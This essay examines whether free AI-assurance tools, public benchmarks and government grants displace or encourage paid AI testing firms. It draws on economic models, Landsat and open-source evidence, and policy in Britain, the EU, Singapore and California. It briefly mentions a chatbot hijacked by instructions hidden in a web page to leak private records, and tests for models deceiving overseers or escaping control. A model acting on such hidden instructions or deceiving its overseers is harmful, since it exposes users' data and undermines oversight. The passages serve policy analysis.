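If a firm's paid service has a quality of 10, a free service of quality 2 helps the firm only if it increases the number of buyers by more than 25%. A free service of quality 6 has to increase it by more than 150%. A limited free sample can therefore be good advertising, while a nearly complete free version would need to create far more new demand.

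### Free kits for ordinary AI assurance

Governments now design free tools to help businesses check how they use AI. In November 2024, Britain's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) opened a consultation on one it had developed, AI Management Essentials (DSIT, 2024). DSIT planned for companies to answer a questionnaire about their own practices, then receive a rating for each section and a list of recommended actions. Singapore's AI Verify has questions about a company's processes, but it also includes open-source software that tests a model for properties such as fairness and robustness.

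The British government wants its free tool to help the paid AI assurance market grow by increasing demand. Pinsent Masons' *UK government outlines actions to facilitate AI assurance market growth* reports that about 524 British firms sold AI assurance, employing more than 12,000 people and generating over £1 billion. The government thought the market could exceed £6.5 billion by 2035. Its intentions don't show what effect the tool will have.

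The tool is a poor substitute for an independent audit. A questionnaire completed by a bank's own staff won't do much to convince a regulator that the bank's lending model is fair. A consultant who charges small companies for a first look at their AI policies is more at risk of losing business, because the tool provides much the same thing. But many of those companies might never have hired a consultant. DSIT's *Guidance for using the AI Management Essentials tool* (2026) describes small and medium-sized businesses as having particular trouble with the complexity of existing standards.

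In the model, this corresponds to a free service of quality 2. The firm's revenue falls from 250 to 200, but it stays in business, and buyers who previously had no service now have one. Total surplus rises as long as the kit costs less than 25. The firm would lose even less if the kit were useful only to companies that would never have paid.

AI Verify is a more direct threat to a vendor that licenses general-purpose testing software than to one that tests a hospital's system on its own patients' records and explains the results to its doctors. As in Tanzania's bed net market, a paid supplier is safest when it sells something the free version lacks.

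We lack direct evidence from the market, such as a founder, investor or buyer saying that a free kit took a sale from a vendor or kept a firm from starting. The number of lost sales could be zero or large. Silence from the industry wouldn't tell us which, because a buyer who chooses a free kit has no reason to tell vendors it never contacted, and people seldom announce companies they decided not to start.

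Price data would be more informative. If free kits displace paid work, basic reviews for small companies should become cheaper relative to independent audits after governments release the kits. The number of new firms offering basic reviews should also fall relative to the number offering audits.

### Who pays for tests of more distant risks

Free and paid work may overlap little because they cover different risks. Leicht argues in *The AI Eval Political Economy* that businesses already have commercial reasons to buy assurance for a narrow range of risks. Donors concerned about AI safety pay for tests of more distant dangers, which that market can't support. For example, a company might buy a check on whether its chatbot gives customers wrong information, while a foundation might pay to find out whether future models could deceive the people who oversee them.

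Economics gives good reason to expect this division, because a company bears much of the cost when its own chatbot misleads a customer. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models such failures mathematically, with one AI developer and several competing businesses that use its AI. An accident costs a business money through lost reputation or regulatory penalties, so each business has a reason to invest in safety. Competition generally leads the businesses to invest even more than would maximize the industry's total profit. The developer may invest too little, because it doesn't receive all the benefits of a safer model.

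Tsoy's model excludes catastrophic risks, and the crowding-out argument is much weaker for them. If an AI model helped someone start a pandemic, most of the harm would fall on people who had never done business with its developer. Developers would therefore have too little reason to pay for tests that might prevent it, so donors who fund those tests are unlikely to take customers from a paid service.

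Leicht offers this division as a description of the field, without data on who buys which tests. It also doesn't hold for cybersecurity, which donors and governments worry about but companies also pay for, as the request to EquiStamp for a harder hacking benchmark shows. A free test of hacking ability could therefore compete with a paid one even if its funders care only about catastrophes.

Whether a free test displaces a firm can also change over time. While a risk seems remote, there may be too few buyers to support even one firm, in which case a free test displaces nobody. If the risk starts to cause real losses, more companies will want the test. In the earlier example, a donor who keeps giving the test away while the market grows from 60 buyers to 150 may keep out a firm that would have taken over the cost of providing it.

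## How free tools and benchmarks lower costs for paid providers

A free product takes customers from a firm only if it can replace what the firm sells, and often the firm can use the product itself. A company that tests chatbots for banks needs software that sends prompts to a model, records the answers and scores them, but its clients pay for the findings and don't care who wrote the software. If the company can download that software for free, it has less to build before its first sale.

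### One more step in the entry model

In the earlier example, a firm with a service of quality 10 stayed out of a market of 100 buyers because a free service of quality 6 had cut its potential revenue to $100,000 a year, below its fixed cost of $150,000. Now suppose the free supplier also publishes its code, and reusing that code cuts the firm's fixed cost to $80,000. The firm enters and makes a profit of $20,000 a year.

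A saving of that size is plausible, since $70,000 pays for only about four months of an engineer who costs $210,000 a year. Buyers also gain, because the 50 who care most about quality pay a total of 100 for the firm's extra quality, which they value at 150. Total surplus is therefore 370, up from 300 when only the free service existed.

The firm would still prefer that the free supplier had never existed, because it would then have made a profit of 100. A free service of quality *f* lowers the firm's revenue by *Nf* / 4. If the service also cuts the firm's fixed cost by *s*, it raises the firm's profit only if

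*s* > *Nf* / 4

With 100 buyers and a free service of quality 6, the saving would have to exceed the firm's entire fixed cost of 150. If the free service has quality 2, a saving of 70 is more than enough.

| Free supply | Firm's fixed cost | Firm's revenue | Firm's profit | Buyers needed to break even |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 150 | 250 | 100 | 60 |
| Service of quality 6, code kept private | 150 | 100 | Stays out | 150 |
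| Service of quality 6, code published | 80 | 100 | 20 | 80 |
| Service of quality 2, code published | 80 | 200 | 120 | 40 |
| Code that is useful only to testing firms | 80 | 250 | 170 | 32 |

A free tool saves a firm the same amount whatever the size of the market, but the revenue the firm loses to it grows with the number of buyers. The tool is therefore most likely to help the firm while the market is young, and may start to hurt it as more customers arrive.

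The model has only one paid firm. In practice, its rivals can download the tool too, and competition may lead firms to pass most of the saving on to customers. There would then be more firms and more testing, which counts as crowding in even if none of the firms became very profitable.

### How firms earn money around free code

Economists have asked why anyone gives away code since at least Lerner and Tirole's *Some Simple Economics of Open Source* (2002). Wright's doctoral dissertation on start-ups cites their article for one reason, which is that programmers can use public code to show employers what they can do. A company needs a different reason, because its competitors can copy whatever it gives away. It has to charge for something the code doesn't include.

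Promptfoo, a company that makes software for testing AI applications, charges for features that large organizations need. According to Sacra's *Free Tier as Distribution Engine*, Promptfoo's free version has every evaluation feature and allows up to 10,000 simulated attacks a month. Paid plans add shared dashboards, access controls, compliance reports and managed deployment. A bank with dozens of developers and a compliance department probably needs these additions, which a developer working alone can do without.

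A firm can also charge for hosting. In August 2025, SiliconANGLE (2025) reported that Mozilla.ai planned a proprietary commercial platform that would run on its own open-source components. Customers would pay to use it online without installing anything. Other firms sell support, charging clients to install free software and adapt it to their systems. A testing firm can also use free software to run its tests while keeping the questions private.

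Some evidence suggests that keeping part of the product exclusive helps. *Open Source Innovation by Software Startup Firms* (2025) examined American start-ups' activity on GitHub, the most widely used site for open-source code. Start-ups that took part in open source were more likely to be acquired or go public, and the difference was larger for those with patents on complementary technology. However, better start-ups may be more likely both to take part in open source and to succeed, so the comparison doesn't prove that giving away code caused their success.

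### Open-source code and new companies

If free code lowers the cost of starting a company, more of it should lead to more companies. *Open Source Software and Global Entrepreneurship* (Wright, Nagle and Greenstein, 2023) tests this across countries. The version of the study in Wright's dissertation covers 207 countries from 2000 to 2016. It measures open-source activity by the number of code changes each country's residents made on GitHub, and counts new technology companies in Crunchbase, a start-up database.

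A 1% increase in a country's contributions predicted 0.2–0.4% more new IT companies the following year, after adjusting for population, income, education and internet use. The average country in the data had about 24 new IT companies a year. If the relationship also held for large changes, doubling such a country's contributions would mean roughly 4–8 more a year.

Programmers in countries with many entrepreneurs might write more open-source code for other reasons, so Wright and colleagues looked for factors that would raise contributions without directly affecting start-ups. They used economic downturns in countries with skilled workforces, where programmers might have more spare time, and government policies that favored open-source software. The estimated effect of contributions on start-ups stayed positive and got larger.

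Neither kind of event is ideal for this purpose. Losing a job in a downturn may itself lead a programmer to start a company, and a government that buys open-source software may give start-ups their first contracts. Wright and colleagues acknowledge that none of their methods is a "silver bullet".

Their study also has a more basic limitation as evidence about free tools. Code on GitHub is as free in Kenya as in California, so the saving in fixed cost doesn't depend on where the code was written. Countries differ in how much their residents contribute, so the result may come mainly from the skills and contacts that people gain by contributing. This would fit the study's finding that the relationship was stronger in richer and better-educated countries.

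Wen, Ceccagnoli and Forman studied a free input whose value differed between markets. In 2005, IBM and the Open Source Development Labs set up a commons of patents that open-source developers could use without fear of a lawsuit. As the commons grew in a software market, more start-ups entered that market with open-source products. The effect was larger where innovations built on earlier ones and where a few owners held most of the patents. The entry model predicts this, because start-ups in those markets would otherwise have had to spend the most on licenses and lawyers.

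### Satellite images and gold exploration

The clearest evidence that a cheap public input can help small firms comes from gold exploration. In 1972 the US government launched the first Landsat satellite to photograph the Earth's surface. Anyone could buy the images for about $10 to $50 each and use them without intellectual property restrictions. The satellite program cost about $125 million at launch, more than a small company could ever have paid.

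Nagaraj (2015), in *The Private Impact of Public Maps*, divided the Earth's land into 9,493 blocks, each the size of one Landsat satellite image. Some blocks had a clear image in 1972, but others didn't have one until years later because the satellites' tape recorders failed or clouds hid the ground. These delays had little to do with how much gold a block contained. Nagaraj could therefore use records of 740 major gold discoveries from 1950 to 1990 to compare how discoveries changed in blocks mapped early and blocks mapped late.

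In the published version, *The Private Impact of Public Data*, Nagaraj found that mapping nearly doubled the rate of significant discoveries. Newer, smaller firms' share of these discoveries rose from about 10% to 25%. In the 2015 version, he estimated that discoveries increased 5.8-fold for these firms and 1.7-fold for established ones, so newer firms gained more without driving out established ones.

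The difference is consistent with Landsat reducing a fixed cost. Established mining companies could often pay for their own aerial surveys, so they learned less from Landsat. Many small firms couldn't afford surveys and had relied on public information and their founders' contacts.

Nagaraj counted gold discoveries, so the study can't show what happened to the companies that sold aerial photographs. Landsat may have taken some of their customers and discouraged investors from launching a commercial imaging satellite before the 1980s, when the first one arrived. Its public images could have crowded out firms that sold maps while crowding in those that used them.

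Landsat's effect was almost three times as strong in places with secure property rights and clear mining regulations, and it didn't help small firms at all in places with poor institutions. A free input is of limited use to a firm that lacks something else it needs. For a firm that tests AI models, that could be computing power or access to the models.

### What the trillion-dollar estimates leave out

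Hoffmann, Nagle and Zhou's *The Value of Open Source Software* (2024) gives much larger numbers, which are less useful here. According to The Stack, a technology news site, the paper estimates the supply-side value of open-source software at $4.15 billion and its value to users at $8.8 trillion. The first figure is the cost of writing the most widely used packages once, and the second counts that cost again for each company that would have to write its own version. The Linux Foundation's *The Economic Value of Open Source Software Contributions* puts the second figure between $2.6 trillion and $13.2 trillion, depending on the assumptions.

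Even if these estimates are right, they measure value to users, not crowding in. A company that saves a million dollars on software might spend it on a new product or pay it to shareholders.

Hoffmann, Nagle and Zhou also estimated that companies would have to spend 3.5 times more on software if open source didn't exist. Some of that money would presumably go to software vendors, so one could cite the same study as evidence that free code has crowded out a lot of paid software. Estimating the net effect on other suppliers would require knowing how many companies exist because of free code and how many it has kept from starting.

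Paid suppliers can also affect free ones. OpenStreetMap is a free map of the world that volunteers draw and correct. Nagaraj and Piezunka found that Google Maps' entry into a country deterred new OpenStreetMap volunteers but motivated committed members to do more. A firm that depends on a volunteer project could also deter new volunteers if its own success makes volunteering seem less worthwhile. The risk is smaller for tools whose main developers are paid by a government or a foundation.

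### Inspect, Docent and Promptfoo

In AI safety, the best-documented free input is Inspect, the UK AI Security Institute's software for building and running tests of AI models. The institute released it in May 2024 under the MIT license, which lets anyone modify the code and sell products that contain it. A companion collection has more than 200 ready-made evaluations.

The UK AI Security Institute's *Releasing AISI's Engineering Playbook* describes how two evaluators use Inspect. Apollo Research tried Inspect for three months and then gave up its own framework, because Inspect had "features which would take us months to build ourselves". METR, a nonprofit evaluator, has built its own cloud testing platform on top of Inspect and contributes improvements to Inspect itself.

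Since Apollo is now a company, this is a case of a free tool lowering a paid provider's costs. It's weaker evidence that free tools bring new firms into the market, because Apollo already existed and had built a framework. The example also comes from Inspect's maker, which has no particular reason to look for firms that Inspect has harmed.

A new firm might save more than Apollo did, since it would never have to build a framework. The institute has also published a guide to the rest of what a testing team needs, including ways to run untrusted code safely and track the cost of using models. According to the guide, every team attempting serious evaluation has tended to develop much of this from scratch.

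Inspect could take sales from companies that sell testing software. A VIPS course page lists Braintrust, a commercial platform, among the alternatives to Inspect, but that doesn't mean buyers switch between them. A product team that wants someone else to manage its testing system may never consider a free framework that it has to run itself.

When an AI agent fails a test, someone has to work out why from a record that can contain hundreds of actions. Docent, a tool from the nonprofit Transluce, analyzes these records and identifies what is driving the results, such as a flaw in the test environment (*Welcome to Docent*). A testing firm that uses it needs less staff time for each client.

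Docent is harder to build a product on than Inspect. Transluce's *Self-hosting* directs most users to the version Transluce runs, and asks "enterprise buyers" and people with sensitive data to contact its team about a separate deployment. A testing firm whose clients won't let data leave their own systems would therefore need an arrangement with Transluce.

A start-up selling software for analyzing test records would face two free competitors, because the UK institute also gives away a similar tool called Inspect Scout. I'd expect more crowding out here than in the other markets around these tools. Software that analyzes one company's records can analyze another's with little extra labor, so a free version can serve nearly everyone.

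Promptfoo's free software had no large donor. Ian Webster wrote the first version on nights and weekends while working at Discord, a messaging company, according to The Next Web's *The open-source AI red-teaming tool used by Fortune 500 companies*. Webster and Michael D'Angelo founded a company around it in 2024 and later added a commercial platform, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to acquire Promptfoo to expand AI application testing capabilities* (2026). By March 2026 the company had venture capital investors and 23 staff, and more than 350,000 developers had used its software.

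That month, OpenAI (2026) announced that it was buying Promptfoo for an undisclosed price. Promptfoo's history shows that a company can give away most of its software and still attract customers, investors and a buyer. It is weak evidence about whether grants have the same effect, since Webster first developed the software in his spare time rather than with a grant.

OpenAI's purchase of Promptfoo matters to other firms that use Promptfoo's code. Webster and D'Angelo promise in *Promptfoo is joining OpenAI* to keep the software open source and to keep supporting other developers' models. Under the MIT license, firms can keep using the code they already have even if that changes. But OpenAI will pay the main developers, so a testing firm that competes with OpenAI's own products would be relying on a rival for improvements.

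OpenAI also plans to build Promptfoo's tests into Frontier, its platform for companies that use AI agents. Frontier customers would then have less reason to buy security tests elsewhere, which could hurt independent sellers as much as a free, donor-funded tool would. Independent auditors face less risk, because a regulator is unlikely to treat OpenAI's tests of its own platform as an independent assessment.

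### Why benchmarks wear out

A testing firm can use a free benchmark in much the same way as free software, but the benchmark becomes less useful even if nobody changes it. Esposito and Zhang (2026), in *The Benchmark Ceiling*, explain why with a model in which a benchmark score, *s*, is

*s* = *q* + ξ + ε / *B*

Here *q* is the AI model's true quality, ξ is any systematic bias in the benchmark, ε is random error, and *B* is the benchmark's validity. Halving the validity doubles the random error in the scores.

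The benchmark's validity is a weighted sum of how well its questions separate the best models from one another. For a single question, this is

φ(θ − *c*) × (1 − *z*)

where θ is the question's difficulty, *c* is the ability of the leading models, and *z* runs from 0 to 1 and measures how far developers or their models already know the question. The function φ is highest when θ equals *c*. A question that every leading model gets right can't separate them, and neither can one that they all get wrong. If *z* rises from 0 to 0.5, perhaps because the question has appeared in training data, it becomes half as useful.

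As models improve, the useful test questions are increasingly the hardest ones. SuperGLUE, a test of language understanding, was designed to replace an easier test called GLUE. Within eighteen months, models were doing better than people on SuperGLUE.

Esposito and Zhang argue that each replacement costs more than the last because fewer people can write the harder questions. Their evidence comes from micro1, a company that recruits professionals to train and evaluate AI. Its workers earned about 15–25% more per hour on average than in their main jobs. The premium was about 28 percentage points higher for the hardest quarter of tasks than for the easiest, after accounting for field, credentials and experience.

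These data show that difficult work pays better, but they don't show how quickly the cost of a benchmark rises as models improve. Many of the tasks were unrelated to benchmarks, and micro1 has a commercial interest in people believing that expert evaluators are scarce. Esposito and Zhang also assume that people will have to write the hard questions. If AI systems can help write and check them, the cost might rise much more slowly or fall.

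### Who pays for new questions

A good benchmark helps researchers, regulators and customers who never pay its maker. Esposito and Zhang call the share of a benchmark's value that its producer can capture the appropriability parameter, α. A private producer chooses its investment, *I*, to maximize

α*V*(*B*) − *C*(*I*)

where *V* is the benchmark's value to everyone and *C* is the cost of the investment. Since α is less than 1, the producer spends less than would be best for society.

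A producer that captures only part of a benchmark's value can spend far too little on it. Suppose that spending *I* thousand dollars on a benchmark creates 20√*I* thousand dollars of value. The best amount to spend is $100,000, which creates $200,000 of value. A producer that can capture only 30% of the value would spend $9,000, creating $60,000. If it could capture 60%, it would spend $36,000.

When α is close to zero, a donor who pays for a benchmark displaces almost no company spending, because no company would have spent much on it. This is true of a public set of questions that anyone can download. Crowding out is more likely if a company has found a way to charge for one.

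The most obvious way to make money from a benchmark is to keep its questions private. The producer can then sell test results or charge developers each time they want a model tested. A client wanted a hacking benchmark of this kind from EquiStamp.

Secrecy also makes the benchmark last longer. In Esposito and Zhang's model, a benchmark loses a fraction δ of its validity each period and gains an amount *A* from new questions. If both stay constant, validity settles where the losses equal the gains, at

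*B* = *A* / δ

If private questions lose their validity half as fast as public ones, the same spending on new questions maintains twice as many valid ones. Keeping questions private therefore makes a benchmark more accurate as well as easier to sell, and a donor who insists on publishing every question may get a worse test.

A buyer can't inspect private questions, so it needs some other reason to trust the results. Esposito and Zhang recommend publishing how the questions were chosen, who wrote them and how the producer checks for leaks, while keeping the questions secret. They also recommend that the people in charge be independent of the companies whose models they test.

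Public benchmarks wear out, which limits how long a one-time grant can keep a firm out of the market. Suppose the free service of quality 6 in the entry model is a public benchmark that loses 20% of its quality each year. After two years its quality is about 3.8, low enough for a firm with a fixed cost of 150 to enter. A donor who pays for new questions every year could keep the firm out indefinitely. But if the donor stopped and nobody else would pay for those questions, everyone could be left with an outdated test until a firm entered.

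AI developers can also pay for benchmarks. In 2024 Anthropic invited outsiders to propose new evaluations and tools, as The Stack reported in *Anthropic dangles funding for AI model risk and capability evaluation tools*. Successful applicants would run a pilot for a few weeks, and Anthropic might then expand the project or sign a letter of intent to buy the finished product. These applicants could also sell their work to others.

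Terms like these increase α, because the producer has a likely customer before it does most of the work and can look for more customers afterwards. They could help a small testing firm start, much as a free tool does. If the firm sells the evaluation to several developers, Anthropic's money has helped create a product that perhaps no developer would have paid for alone.

A developer may pay for tests that make its own models look good. Esposito and Zhang show that the incentive to influence a benchmark grows with the rewards for a high score. Without changing anyone's results, a developer whose models are good at programming but bad at admitting uncertainty can fund a programming benchmark and choose not to fund one that tests whether models admit uncertainty. Donors could do more by funding the uncertainty benchmark than by adding to the programming one, and they would be less likely to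 displace a developer's money.

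## How free work creates demand for paid assurance

Many companies that use AI have never paid an outsider to test it. Free safety work can give them a reason to start by revealing a danger, helping them tell good tests from bad ones, or providing a test that lawmakers and insurers then require.

### Doubling the number of buyers

In the entry model, a free service of quality 6 kept a firm with a fixed cost of 150 (in thousands of dollars) out of a market of 100 buyers. Suppose the same free service also attracts 100 new buyers with the same range of tastes. The firm's revenue is now

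200 × (10 − 6) / 4 = 200

so it enters and makes a profit of 50.

This is still less than the 100 it would have made from the original buyers if the free service had never existed. But the firm now has 100 paying customers, up from 50. The free service has increased the number of paid tests but reduced the amount spent on them, so whether it has crowded paid testing in or out depends on which of the two we count.

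| Buyers | Quality of free service | Customers if the firm enters | Revenue if it enters | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | No free service | 50 | 250 | 100 |
| 100 | 6 | 50 | 100 | Stays out |
| 200 | 6 | 100 | 200 | 50 |
| 250 | 6 | 125 | 250 | 100 |
| 200 | No free service | 100 | 500 | 350 |

The number of buyers there would have been without free work also matters. If free work increases the number of buyers from 50 to 200, it displaces no firm, because 50 buyers were too few to support one.

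The last row of the table shows what happens if published research alone brings in the new buyers. A paper can't replace a test, so the firm gets the extra demand without the competition.

### Danger, quality and requirements

Suppose a researcher shows that instructions hidden in a web page can make a customer service chatbot reveal private records. Companies with similar chatbots learn that they may have the same problem, but not whether they do. To find out, they need their own chatbots tested, and some companies will pay for that.

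This works best for failures that would cost the buyer money. Free research on catastrophic risks, where most of the harm would fall on people other than the buyer, is more likely to create paying customers by persuading a government to require tests.

Even a worried buyer may not pay if it can't tell which tests are good. If half the firms sell tests of quality 10, half sell tests of quality 2, and buyers can't tell them apart, buyers will expect an average quality of 6. If free tests of quality 6 are also available, nobody has a reason to pay, and the good firms fail along with the bad ones. A free benchmark that measured how well each firm finds known faults would let the good firms charge for their extra quality again.

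Britain seems to have this problem. DSIT's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) says the quality of what the country's assurance firms sell is unclear, and cites a World Privacy Forum report suggesting that up to 38% of AI governance tools may use metrics that could cause harm. One response is to build a service on a shared standard, as the British Standards Institution does by selling tests of algorithms and datasets that use a published international standard for measuring bias.

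A legal requirement can bring in buyers who would otherwise never pay. If a law required all 100 original buyers to get an audit, and the free service didn't qualify, the firm could cover its fixed cost by charging each of them 1.5, less than the 2 it would charge when competing with the free service for voluntary customers. But if a nonprofit offered a qualifying audit for free, all the extra work might go to the nonprofit.

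Insurers can have a similar effect without a law. Armilla's *What It Will Take to Fix the AI Assurance Market* discusses lower premiums for companies that get independent assessments. For example, a company that pays $100,000 a year for insurance would save $4,000 by buying a $6,000 audit that earned it a 10% discount, even if it had no interest in the results. Armilla insures AI risks, so it would benefit from this arrangement. Insurers would need evidence that companies that pass a test have fewer losses. One testing firm would struggle to collect that evidence alone, but public research could help provide it.

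### A free catalogue of cyberattacks

Cybersecurity has had a free common measure since 2015, when MITRE, a nonprofit that runs research centers for the US government, released ATT&CK to the public. ATT&CK is a catalogue of methods that real attackers have used, such as stealing passwords from a computer's memory. Each method has its own number, and companies can use the catalogue in commercial products without paying.

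Many companies sell security testing based on ATT&CK, MITRE's free catalogue of attack methods. AttackIQ and SafeBreach, for instance, sell software that imitates these methods inside a customer's network and shows which ones its defenses missed. MITRE itself charges security vendors to test their products against methods from the catalogue and makes the results public.

The catalogue is a poor substitute for either product, because knowing that attackers steal passwords doesn't tell a company whether attackers could steal its passwords. In the model's terms, the catalogue can increase the number of buyers and make quality easier to judge while taking almost no sales from either product.

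But ATT&CK didn't create this market. AttackIQ and SafeBreach both started before MITRE released the catalogue, and companies already had reason to want protection from hackers. It's hard to tell how much of the industry's later growth came from a common vocabulary and how much from more frequent attacks.

Vendors may also stop taking part in a common test. Microsoft, Palo Alto Networks and SentinelOne skipped MITRE's 2025 round, saying they wanted to concentrate on their own products. A public comparison is less useful to buyers if some of the largest sellers are missing.

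MITRE has a similar catalogue of attacks on AI systems, called ATLAS. It could help AI testing firms in the same way, though AI buyers may need more persuading that the listed attacks will happen to them.

### What Britain's market figures include

The UK government has tried to measure the AI assurance market and identify why it isn't larger. The earlier figures of 524 firms and £1.01 billion come from DSIT's *Assuring a Responsible Future for AI* (2024). The £1.01 billion is gross value added, the value of what firms produce minus the goods and services they buy to produce it.

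DSIT hired the consultancy Frontier Economics to estimate the size of the market. Another firm, DG Cities, surveyed 1,347 business leaders in seven industries and interviewed 30 senior figures from three sectors.

The definition of assurance was broad. It covered technical tools for assessing AI systems, but also consulting, training and help with setting up internal procedures. The 524 firms were:

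- 84 specialized AI assurance companies
- 225 AI developers
- 182 diversified firms, which sell assurance alongside other services
- 33 companies that use AI and do assurance in-house

The specialists contributed £0.36 billion of the £1.01 billion total, so nearly two-thirds came from firms whose main business was something else. DSIT says third-party firms make up a relatively small part of the market. It also gives a figure of 161 UK-based assurance firms from the same 2024 analysis, without explaining how this relates to the 524. The total is therefore a poor measure of how much companies pay independent evaluators.

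The number of specialists seems to have grown quickly, from 17 in a 2023 government study to 84, although some of the increase may reflect a more thorough search. DSIT left nonprofits and universities out of the count because they don't sell commercial services, so the figures can't show whether paid firms grew more slowly where free work was common.

Frontier Economics' *Unlocking the growth potential of the UK's AI assurance market* projects that the market will reach about £6.5 billion by 2035. It assumes that growth continues at about the rate of the previous five years, which works out at roughly 18% a year from 2024. In 2025 DSIT gave a figure of £18.8 billion, which would require growth of about 30% a year for eleven years.

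The higher figure assumes that Britain overcomes the barriers to widespread AI adoption, so it is not a forecast under current policy. DSIT put the UK's mature market for cybersecurity assurance at nearly £4 billion, and AI assurance would have to become more than four times as large to reach the higher figure. This is possible if companies use AI for most of their work, but the projection reflects assumptions about the future of AI more than the effect of free tools.

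### The barriers that firms and government name

Frontier Economics identified four main barriers to growth. Buyers know less than sellers about quality, and some benefits of assurance go to people who don't pay for it. The future of the AI market is uncertain, and companies find it hard to coordinate, for instance on a common standard.

DSIT lists four problems: unclear quality, a shortage of skills, limited access to information about AI systems, and too little collaborative research. It also says that market incentives to invest in new methods are weak. Whittaker's *AI assurance* summarizes an earlier complaint about inconsistent terms, such as Britain's use of "AI assurance" for what American standards call "AI risk management". *DSIT's AI Assurance Roadmap Takes its Next Step* (2026), by the industry association techUK, adds the lack of a clear career path and a professional body.

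None of these lists includes free competitors. This is some evidence that free competitors aren't a major problem for ordinary AI assurance, because firms struggling to compete with a free government tool would have good reason to tell the government. But DSIT publishes free tools itself and may not have asked about them, and any firms that free tools kept from starting couldn't have answered.

Free work could still affect most of the barriers, for better or worse:

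| Barrier | How free work could help | How it could hurt |
|---|---|---|
| Buyers don't understand the risks | Research shows how systems fail | A free checklist reassures companies that need a proper test |
| Buyers can't judge quality | Public standards make firms comparable | A flawed free metric spreads widely |
| Too few skilled staff | Grants train new evaluators | Nonprofits and government institutes hire the people firms need |
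| Clients won't share information | Public research develops safer ways to give access | Probably little effect |
| Weak incentives to invest | Firms can build on free methods | Free rivals reduce the return on new products |

Public money can reduce some problems, such as the information barrier, without taking sales from anyone. A client may refuse to show an auditor its training data for fear of leaks. The UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the nonprofit OpenMined have piloted secure enclaves, which are protected computing environments for evaluating AI without exposing confidential material. If the technique works well, paid auditors could use it too.

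### Britain's grants and Singapore's introductions

In September 2025 the British government announced an £11 million AI Assurance Innovation Fund for new ways to find and address the risks of highly capable AI. DSIT planned to open the first round in spring 2026. The OECD policy database entry *UK AI Assurance Innovation Fund* (2026), updated in late July, still referred to grants the fund "will issue". DSIT doesn't appear to have announced an open call or any awards by late 2026.

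The fund is small compared with the market DSIT hopes to create. Its total budget is about 1% of the market's estimated value in 2024, and a sixth of the AI Security Institute's 2025/26 budget.

Its effect on firms will depend partly on who owns the results. DSIT's earlier Fairness Innovation Challenge awarded over £500,000 to four teams to develop ways of auditing AI for bias, and their methods are now publicly available. Other firms can use these methods but may find it harder to sell similar ones. A grant that let the winner keep ownership of its product would benefit that firm more, but everyone else less.

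Other parts of the government's plan have moved faster. In June 2026, techUK reported the launch of a consortium to develop a voluntary code of ethics, define the skills auditors need and work out what information clients should give auditors. This work could help buyers recognize a competent auditor, although a voluntary code does little if poor auditors can sign it too.

Singapore tried a more direct way to create customers. In February 2025, its AI Verify Foundation launched the Global AI Assurance Pilot, which paired organizations using generative AI with firms that could test it. By the end of May, the pilot had matched 17 organizations with 16 testing firms.

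The pilot was unlikely to take customers from the testing firms, because those firms did the testing. The government helped them find clients and published lessons from the work. A hospital that had never bought a test could see what one involved, and a testing firm could learn about a hospital's needs.

However, the organizations volunteered, so they were probably more interested in testing than most. The number of matches also doesn't show how many would have hired a tester anyway. A better measure would be how many paid for another test after the pilot, compared with similar organizations that didn't take part.

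### Legal demand in Europe and California

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to evaluate them for serious risks. The European Commission gained the power to enforce this in August 2026. The Act doesn't require an outsider to do the evaluation, but the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, goes further. Developers can sign the Code to help show they comply with the Act. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI signed it, and Meta refused.

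Signatories agree to have qualified independent evaluators test their models, as well as testing the models themselves. They can skip the independent testing if a model is at least as safe as a comparable one that has already gone through the process, or if they searched early and couldn't find a qualified evaluator.

The exception for a failed search makes free work more important. If nobody outside the companies knows how to test whether a model could escape human control, a developer can comply without hiring anyone. Grants for training evaluators and publishing methods make the exception harder to use, so they can increase demand for paid tests even if the buyers never read the research.

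The Code also asks developers to give some outside evaluators free access to their models after release. This makes unpaid testing cheaper for universities and nonprofits, so the Code may encourage both free and paid work.

California created an official status for auditors before requiring anyone to hire one. Governor Gavin Newsom signed two laws on September 9, 2026. The first, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), requires a state agency to set criteria by 2028 for designating "independent verification organizations" with expertise in assessing AI risks. These organizations can charge market rates to the companies they assess, but their fees can't depend on the results.

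The law explicitly doesn't require AI companies to hire an assessor. *Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, from Sen. Jerry McNerney's office, calls the system voluntary. In a lawsuit over harm caused by AI, an audit that meets the state's standards would be relevant evidence but wouldn't settle the case. According to Armilla, SB 813 would have protected developers from such lawsuits if independent panels approved their models. That would have given companies a much stronger reason to buy an assessment, but it could also have left victims without compensation when an assessor missed something.

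The second law regulates the sellers. CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) describes a public registry of AI auditors, due by January 2029. After that, anyone who offers, sells or conducts a covered audit in California must register and pay an annual fee. SB 813 defines a covered audit as one that checks the internal controls a company needs to comply with state law, so many other safety tests probably wouldn't count.

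Registration could help good firms stand out, but it adds to their fixed costs. Licensed accountants who meet certain conditions are exempt from some of the reporting and independence rules, which may give accounting firms an advantage over small AI specialists. The wording covers anyone who conducts an audit, so a nonprofit that works for free would apparently have to register too.

California may still decide to require outside evaluation. Lost Coast Outpost's *‘Evaluators’ Are Supposed to Keep AI From Killing Us All. No Pressure* (2026) reports that Newsom asked a group of experts to recommend by November whether the most powerful AI companies should have to accept evaluators who work inside them. Some companies already do so voluntarily.

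### Laws, incidents and research

If demand for assurance rises after a wave of free research, the research may not have caused it. Suppose the market grows from 100 buyers to 200, with 60 of the new buyers responding to laws and incidents and 40 to research. The market would still reach 160 buyers without the research, and the firm would enter, but it would reach only 140 without the laws and incidents, and the firm would stay out. Crediting the research with all 100 new buyers would wrongly suggest that the firm entered because of it.

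The British evidence mostly supports causes other than free safety research. DSIT found that most buyers wanted assurance to protect their reputations, and that a growing number were looking to foreign rules such as the EU AI Act and New York's law on bias audits. Demand was strongest in industries already used to managing risk, including financial services and pharmaceuticals. DRCF, a forum of British regulators, attributes the growth to wider use of AI and the need to meet governance standards.

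Business leaders were also much less familiar with the methods that AI researchers had promoted. In DSIT's survey, 98% knew about risk assessments and 94% about compliance audits, but only 37% knew about model cards (short documents describing a model's uses and limits) and 35% about red teaming (attacking a system to find its weaknesses). As of 2024, free research had not made its methods well known to potential customers, though familiarity has probably risen since.

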